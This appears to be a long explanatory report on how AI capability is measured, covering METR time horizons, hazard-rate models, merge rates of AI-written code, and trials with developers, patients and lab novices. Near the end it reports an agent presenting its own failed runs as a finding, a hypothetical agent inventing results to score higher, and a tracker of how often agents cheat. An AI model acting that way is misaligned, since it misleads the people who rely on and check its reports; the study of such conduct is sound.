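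Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, its error rate would have been about one in 10,000 per step. This is consistent with LeCun's formula, because by 2025 the error rate on a simple step had become small enough for the formula to allow very long outputs. Addition is a favourable case, though, since a model can add the numbers in any order and does not have to work through them one by one.

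Even a carefully measured error rate may not carry over from a short task to a longer one that starts with the same steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this on chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In later experiments, most of this effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more answers made little difference by itself. The gap was even larger for gpt-oss-20b on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

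Errors were also more frequent in the second half of the 48-step task. If the error rate per step were constant, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. Qwen3-8B's success rate on 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than this predicts. Both models are small and the problems are artificial, but the experiments show that a per-step error rate can depend on the task the step belongs to.

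### How METR measures a time horizon

Outside such experiments, it is rarely clear what counts as a step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it. Its 170 tasks, mostly in software, take people from one second to about 30 hours. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes 3 seconds, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

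People with relevant expertise attempted most of the tasks under timed conditions. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and a program scored the results. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the Epoch index, to its successes and failures:

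$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

$P(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. With $\alpha = 3.54$ and $\beta = 0.6$, this horizon is about 60 minutes, and the chance of success is 80% for tasks of about 12 minutes.

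METR (2026) explains that a one-hour horizon means the agent can replace an hour of human labour half the time, and that the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. It does not mean that the agent can work unattended for an hour.

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon among leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

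### Do agents have a half-life?

The time horizon summarises how success falls with length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work that a person would need. Statisticians call such a rate a hazard. A constant hazard makes success decay as a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon $h$ becomes a half-life:

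$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. To find the 80% horizon, set $P(t)$ to 0.8 and solve for $t$:

$$t_{80} = h \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,h$$

An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes. Measured 80% horizons are usually shorter. Kwa and colleagues put them at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would be 12 minutes for this agent. The table compares the prediction with METR's estimates for three models. The GPT-5 and o3 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *The Ineliminable Anchor*.

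| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant hazard | 80% horizon as METR estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but far too high for GPT-5. Someone who needs 80% reliability and uses GPT-5's half-life to estimate how long its tasks can be will give it tasks almost twice as long as it can handle at that reliability.

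Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, later withdrew the hypothesis. Researchers had fitted a more flexible curve:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant; when it is lower, the hazard seems to fall as the task goes on. Fits for leading models gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.7, an agent with a 60-minute horizon has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, which matches the ratio Kwa and colleagues reported. On this reading, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

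Zhao shows that the curve cannot support that reading, because it compares success on different tasks and does not track an agent's progress within one. An agent could have a half-life of 20 minutes on hard tasks and 311 minutes on easy tasks, with half of all tasks of each type and a constant hazard within each task. It would succeed on 12.5% of hard one-hour tasks and 87.5% of easy ones, which averages 50%. Its 80% horizon would be about 13 minutes, and it would complete 29% of four-hour tasks. An agent with a single half-life of 60 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and complete 6% of four-hour tasks. The combined curve seems to show a falling hazard only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy type.

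Repeated attempts at the same task provide further evidence about whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same type. The length at which an agent has a 50% chance of four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon, however much tasks differ in difficulty. According to Zhao, an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times this length. In the model Zhao uses, this corresponds to a hazard that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

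That conclusion assumes that the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task, and that long tasks include the same mix of easy and hard types as short ones. If long tasks are also harder per minute, a constant hazard would produce the same results. Zhao's experiment with 24 and 48 steps shows that the first assumption can fail, and METR's data cannot test it because nobody has run METR's tasks at two lengths. We therefore cannot tell from the time-horizon curve whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. Finding out requires recording where in a task each attempt goes wrong.

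### Length, knowledge and difficulty

Long tasks are probably harder minute for minute. Speeding up the trading program involves writing code for graphics chips, and a person who does not know how cannot do it by making 9,600 correct three-second decisions. An agent may likewise fail at a long task because it lacks some piece of knowledge, even if it almost never slips on the steps it knows. This objection applies to the whole approach of multiplying errors. Halving the error rate on familiar steps will roughly double the horizon if slips cause most failures, but it may hardly change the horizon if missing knowledge causes them.

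GPT-5 looked up and added 2,176 numbers with 80% reliability. If a person takes 5 seconds per number, that is about three hours of work, but GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was only 25 minutes. The 5 seconds is a guess, and the two tests differ in many ways, but GPT-5's limit on METR's tasks evidently did not depend on the number of steps alone. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. They attributed the growth in horizons to better reasoning and tool use, as well as to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

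How long a person takes on a task also depends on what they know. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Using the contractors' times makes an agent's horizon longer, even though the agent is no more capable. METR's horizons therefore describe work by people who know the field but not the particular project.

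Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how difficulty changes with human time. They re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve $f$ that could only stay level or rise:

$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

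Each AI system has its own $\alpha$, but all share the same $\beta$ and $f$. A second version also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The fitted curve rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks that take a person half an hour were only a little harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes.

This is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard. An agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks should then complete only $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of 30-minute tasks, which are 15 times as long. Because of the flat stretch, a model whose horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

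Both of Nguyen and Fithian's versions predicted held-out results better than METR's type of curve on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The gain was concentrated among systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date mostly from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

They plotted each system's ability, $\alpha$, without converting it into time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the improved horizons they had estimated did. METR's chart may therefore work better as a ranking of general ability on this suite than as a literal measure of hours. In that case, it has no natural unit, like the Epoch index.

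Repeated attempts in the same data confirm that length leaves out much of what makes a task hard. If length alone determined an agent's chance of success and attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An agent with a one-hour horizon can therefore do some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and its chance of success on a particular one is usually not close to 50%. A user with one particular task may learn more from a few trial runs than from the task's length.

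### Running out of long tasks

The measurement is now weakest for the longest tasks, the range that the leading models have reached. For 29% of the 228 tasks, there were too few successful timed attempts by people, so an expert estimated how long the task takes. These estimates are most common among the longest tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have measured times.

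Agents have also become too good for the suite to measure well. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described it as nearly saturated. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its estimate for the previous version, Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The central estimate more than doubled, but the intervals overlap between about 5 and 20 hours. METR's margins had historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

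Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated 50% horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people 30 hours, about the longest in the suite. If its 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, the ratio Kwa and colleagues found was typical, then its 50% horizon is 150 hours. If the ratio is 2.75, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon is about 83 hours. No task in the suite is long enough to show which figure is right. *How to game the METR plot* points out that success on a few of the long tasks, whether through luck or overfitting, can raise the estimate considerably.

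In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results and reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working month around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues, extending the earlier trend in 2025, had expected this to happen between late 2028 and early 2031. Cotra's January 2026 forecast was also too low, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year.

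METR has typically collected about four human attempts per task. At that rate, timing people on 50 tasks of 40 hours each would take 8,000 hours, more than three times the total that Kwa and colleagues recorded for their whole study. Longer tasks will therefore probably rely even more on estimated times. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with time beyond the present range, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship may have further flat or steep stretches.

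METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that a time horizon based on automatically scored tasks does not carry over to work that depends on judgement, even if it would take a person just as long. The results do not show how far behind the models are. If no design is useful, the test cannot distinguish a model that came close from one that did not.

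Developers' records of their own use provide similar evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as the one Google reported. The extrapolation estimated models' METR horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion and part from how the companies measured their own work. Even a large error in the conversion would leave a substantial gap, and explaining it would require evidence from the work itself, not just more benchmark tasks.

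## From benchmark tasks to real work and real users

Benchmark tasks have to be scorable, so their writers supply a clear request, all the necessary materials and a rule for judging whether the result is right. Real work rarely comes in that form. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

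A model can earn full marks on a benchmark task without being able to do the job it is based on. Suppose an editor asks a colleague for a chart of AI companies' revenues without mentioning that the organisation labels lines directly instead of using a legend, that one of the figures is in dispute, or that the article is really about costs. The colleague knows some of this and asks about the rest. Someone who turns the request into a benchmark task must either include all of this in the instructions, which removes much of the difficulty, or leave it out of the scoring.

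Some newer benchmarks closely imitate office work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes a task in which the model acts as a supervisor at a private investigation firm and uses two field reports and some images to write a report on an insurance claim. Epoch AI expects scores on such benchmarks to track usefulness, but considers the tasks too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job. The insurance task, for example, ends with one document and involves no follow-up questions from a client.

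In Kane's scheme, these omissions weaken the extrapolation step, which has to be supported by evidence from real work. Researchers have collected such evidence by having a model's output judged by the people who would have to use it, and by measuring how well people do when given a model.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows an unusually direct comparison because automatic tests and human reviewers can check the same piece of code. In open-source projects, contributors propose changes, and maintainers, the people responsible for the project, decide whether to merge them into the shared code.

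METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports how an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed hidden tests written by the original human authors 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts and judged that a maintainer could merge none of them without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed every test.

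| Problem found in review | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The two columns hardly differ below the first row. In this small sample, code that worked was about as likely as broken code to lack documentation or break the project's formatting rules, so a higher test score would not be a reason to expect fewer of those problems. The working code still had value, since METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to bring each of the four passing attempts up to standard, a third of the average time to write a change from scratch.

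Four attempts are too few to estimate a merge rate. If half of all test-passing code were good enough to merge, four rejections in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

METR addressed these weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks. The changes came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes. METR divided each model's merge rate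 by this baseline, so a model whose code the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After that adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without it. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks on average, so the adjusted merge rate was a little over 30%, and roughly half of the code that passed its tests would not have been good enough to merge.

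Maintainers rejected some of the code for its style, and some because it did not fix the reported fault or broke something elsewhere in the program. Rejections of the second kind are failures of Kane's scoring step, because the tests passed faulty code. Rejections of working code for ignoring the project's conventions are failures of extrapolation, and only these would remain if the tests were perfect. The mix of reasons differed between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, 61 and 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

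The maintainers never sent anything back for revision, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of meeting the standard, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which made the study more lenient. METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but this result is fragile. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time, and it reverses in one of the three projects.

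Automatic tests can also understate models' ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that contributors write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This does not seem to have distorted METR's result much. In a check of 27 tasks on which models had failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted the code on only one. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and an unscreened benchmark could understate models' ability by more.

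### More code, and how much more software

A merge decision covers one piece of code. A model's effect on a developer's productivity also depends on the time people spend asking for the code, checking it and repairing it.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI tools. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The best models at the time solved 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

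Simple arithmetic shows how such a model can fail to save time. Let $T$ be the time the developer would need without AI and $q$ the chance that the model's attempt is worth repairing. Let $r$ be the time for the repair and $c$ the time spent writing the request, waiting and reading the result. If the developer starts again by hand after a bad attempt, the expected time is

$$c + q\,r + (1-q)\,T$$

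METR's study of 18 tasks suggests values of 78 minutes for $T$, 26 minutes for $r$ and 0.38 for $q$. The last two terms then total about 58 minutes, so AI saves time only if $c$ is below 20 minutes. If $c$ is 35 minutes, the task takes 19% longer than it would without AI. The developers in the trial worked with their tools step by step rather than waiting for one complete attempt, so this calculation is only an illustration and does not explain METR's figure. It does show that AI with a success rate that sounds useful may not save the user any time. If $q$ rose to 0.8 with the same 35 minutes of overhead, the task would take about 9% less time than without AI.

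METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported early results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers were no longer willing to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the study. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial missed the largest time savings.

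A third design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times, so the newer model was considerably more useful on this task. However, a computer could time the outcome, and no colleague had to approve or maintain the new script.

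Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Taking the highest figure, each release now involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 divided by 1.3). A later stage, such as review, may not have sped up. For example, a team that used to write and review ten changes a week may now write 28 but have time to review only 13. Releases may also have become larger, or people may be writing programs they never release. The figures alone don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that the volume of code can't be used as a measure of the software that reaches users.

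### A model as a new employee

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, where its staff know what a good result looks like. In the first attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks meant to be hard for AI. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get agents to complete it, but the agents failed all three.

The later version is more systematic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe six models' attempts at 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Epoch AI's staff graded the work by the requirements they apply to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements, and their scores on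 Epoch's capability index were also close, at 166 and 169.

In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a new round with six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but Fable averaged 82% on Epoch AI's tasks and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. The index therefore did not predict the 17-point difference, though a small set of tasks from one organisation can measure it only roughly.

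A model can meet an average of 82% of requirements and still fail every task, because a piece of work has to meet all of its requirements. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 about 2% of the time. A person finishing the work may also have more than 18% of it left to do. They have to check everything to find out which parts are wrong, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones.

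Their examples suggest that the models lacked judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A test that checked whether the code ran and produced a results table would have recorded a success. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and given many examples of the house style to follow, but it crammed in so much information that the graphic was unreadable. Models did better on coding and data analysis, where the request defines most of what counts as a good answer.

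In the November round, models tended to stay with their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness is a problem if another copy of the model replaces the human reviewer, because a reviewer that cannot recognise better work will let the faults through.

The two leading models rank in the opposite order on another selection of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, a difference of about six tasks if every task counts equally. The ranking also depends on choices that have little to do with ability. Safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity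 and alignment, and excluding those fields while giving partial credit changes the leaderboard. GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall despite doing badly in software engineering, so a software company that chose a model by its overall score could choose the wrong one.

Kan and colleagues also mention that many users dislike working with OpenAI's latest models. They treat this as a sign of how pleasant a model is, separate from its intelligence. That distinction is reasonable for tasks a model completes alone, but less so when a person has to explain what they want, read the replies and decide what to trust, because a model that communicates badly will then produce worse results.

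### When the user is part of the system

The clearest evidence that communication matters comes from a trial of medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave each of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom one of ten descriptions of a medical problem written by doctors. They asked participants what condition might be causing the problem and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

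| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The transcripts show two points at which the information was lost. Many participants left out symptoms that the written description contained, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only roughly two thirds of the conversations. Participants then had to pick it out from the other suggestions, and often did not. If nearly all those who named a relevant condition got it from the model, about half of the people who saw the right answer kept it:

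$$0.67 \times 0.5 \approx 0.34$$

A model with perfect medical knowledge could still fail users at both points. Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The second column, which covers the decision, matters more to a patient than the more striking fall in diagnosis from 95% to about a third. The models scored only 56% on the decision even with the full description, so their advice was mediocre before any user was involved, and the score fell by about 12 points once users were. A developer who had tested the models on the decision instead of the diagnosis would have been much less surprised by the results with users.

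Bean and colleagues also had another language model play the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, so they did not reveal the problem either. The participants were not ill themselves, which could have affected the results in either direction. Someone in pain knows more about the pain than a written description conveys, but may be less able to think clearly. All three models in the study date from 2024, before reasoning models were common. A newer model might ask about the missing symptoms, but finding out would require testing it with people again.

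### From written biology to the laboratory

In biology, models have outscored experts on written tests of knowledge and of how to plan and troubleshoot experiments. Models also improve novices' scores on such tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used only written questions and programming tasks, reported that novices with models were "4.16 times" as accurate as novices with ordinary internet access. That number is derived from odds. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.4. Novices with models often scored close to human experts or higher. The one test on which models made no clear difference required long written answers.

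Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such an advantage carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. All participants worked on the same laboratory tasks without human guidance, and assessors who did not know who had used AI judged the results.

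The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The models were those that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered between June and August 2025. When the trial began, the companies' leading models were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026. The researchers had the safety filters turned off, so blocked answers do not explain the result.

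With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The ratio between the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut completions to a quarter or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at partial progress. People with models were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. In the most routine task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and its interval includes no effect.

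The records suggest why scores on written tests overstated how much the models would help. Models gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but often got the details wrong in a task that required precise technical choices. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Beginners also learn some things more easily by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants who used the models lost confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

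The trial shows that a model can beat experts on written tests without enabling novices to perform like experts in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that models give no practical help, and it does not rule out a 2.5-fold benefit. For a company deciding on safeguards, the upper end of the interval and the age of the models are more relevant than the headline result.

### Where benchmark scores were right, or too low

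These studies mostly compare a score with a standard of professional work, and models fall short of that standard. Benchmarks seem more reliable for comparing models with each other. In METR's study of maintainers, newer models that passed more tests also produced more code that maintainers would accept, though the acceptance rate was always lower than the test pass rate. In METR's pilot, people who worked with Fable 5 did better than those who worked with the older Opus 4.6. A large gain on benchmarks is therefore reasonable evidence of some gain in usefulness, but a small difference in scores between two leading models is poor evidence of which will do a particular job better.

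Benchmark scores can also be too low, for instance when a test runs the model in simpler software than its real users have. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that software engineers saw a dramatic change between April and December 2025, and that much of it came from Claude Code and Codex, the programs in which developers run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It says METR's results missed the change because METR did not test those programs. The argument draws on engineers' experience and does not measure the difference. But surrounding software can clearly have a large effect, since one team's agent solved nearly twice as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as another's with the same model.

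Scores from a single attempt also understate what a model can contribute when checking many attempts takes little effort. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose many changes to a program and an automatic evaluator keeps the best. One of its discoveries, a rule for scheduling jobs in data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The models could fail on almost every proposal without harming the result. A customer who receives one answer from a chatbot has no such evaluator, so the same failure rate would make the model useless to them.

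Models may also be able to complete very long projects before ordinary benchmarks include tasks long enough to show it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark developed with METR in which models code for weeks without help to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. Rebuilding a program is long, real work, but the original program defines what the copy must do, so the task has few of the unstated requirements that caused models to fail at Epoch AI.

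### Gaps that have narrowed

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses tasks from real freelance projects in areas such as product design, game development and data analysis, and measures how often a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that when the index appeared in October 2025, a panel of 40 judges accepted only 2.5% of the work of the best agent, Manus. By July 2026 the best success rate was 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026). This was a more than sixfold increase in nine months, but a reasonable client would still have rejected about five in six projects.

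Progress on Epoch AI's tasks has been uneven. Anthropic's best score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. Two Claude models matched an outside contractor, but not an employee, at analysing a data centre. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

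The results of the developer trials changed from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year. In the maintainers' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where passing tests had been least informative. The study includes no model released after September 2025, so its figure of about half should not be applied to current agents without new reviews.

As models improve, the mistakes that remain may become harder to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a benchmark of 91 tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, which a reviewer notices at once. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from comparing several sources. A reviewer has to make the same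 comparison to catch these errors, so checking can take more work even as the error rate falls.

Another gap had hardly narrowed by mid-2026. Employees get better at a job by doing it, but Epoch AI found little evidence that models learned from experience when it had them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. A model may therefore keep making a newcomer's mistakes unless somebody writes the lessons into its instructions.

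The trials on medical advice and laboratory work tested models from 2024 and mid-2025, and higher scores on written tests since then are weak evidence that the gaps have closed. The medical models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement on that measure. The limiting factor for their users was how well the models drew out missing symptoms and made the right answer stand out. A newer model could have improved at both, or at neither, without its score changing.

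## From what a model says in tests to what it does

The trials with developers, patients and laboratory novices measured how well people and models do a job. They provide little evidence about what a model will do when it could also finish the job in a dishonest or harmful way. Before an agent gets access to real systems, AI developers and regulators can look at its capability scores, ask it how it would behave, or put it in a test that gives it an incentive to misbehave. Each method relies on an inference about how the agent will act, and each can fail in a different way.

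### Why a capability score leaves conduct open

The blog post *evals narrow and wide* (2025) points out that a single score can't show both the best a model could achieve and how likely it is to behave that way in use. Suppose two agents each solve 80 of 100 tasks. On the other 20, the first agent reports that it failed and the second invents a result. Both score 80% if the scorer catches every invention, but if it misses five, the second agent scores 85% and ranks higher because of its dishonesty.

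The rate of harm also mixes the two properties:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

A weak model that attempts something harmful in 40% of runs and succeeds in 5% of those attempts causes harm in 2% of runs. So does a strong model that attempts it in 4% of runs and succeeds half the time. If the weak model's successor still attempts it in 40% of runs but succeeds half the time, the rate of harm rises to 20% solely because the model is more capable.

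In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% of runs, followed by Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

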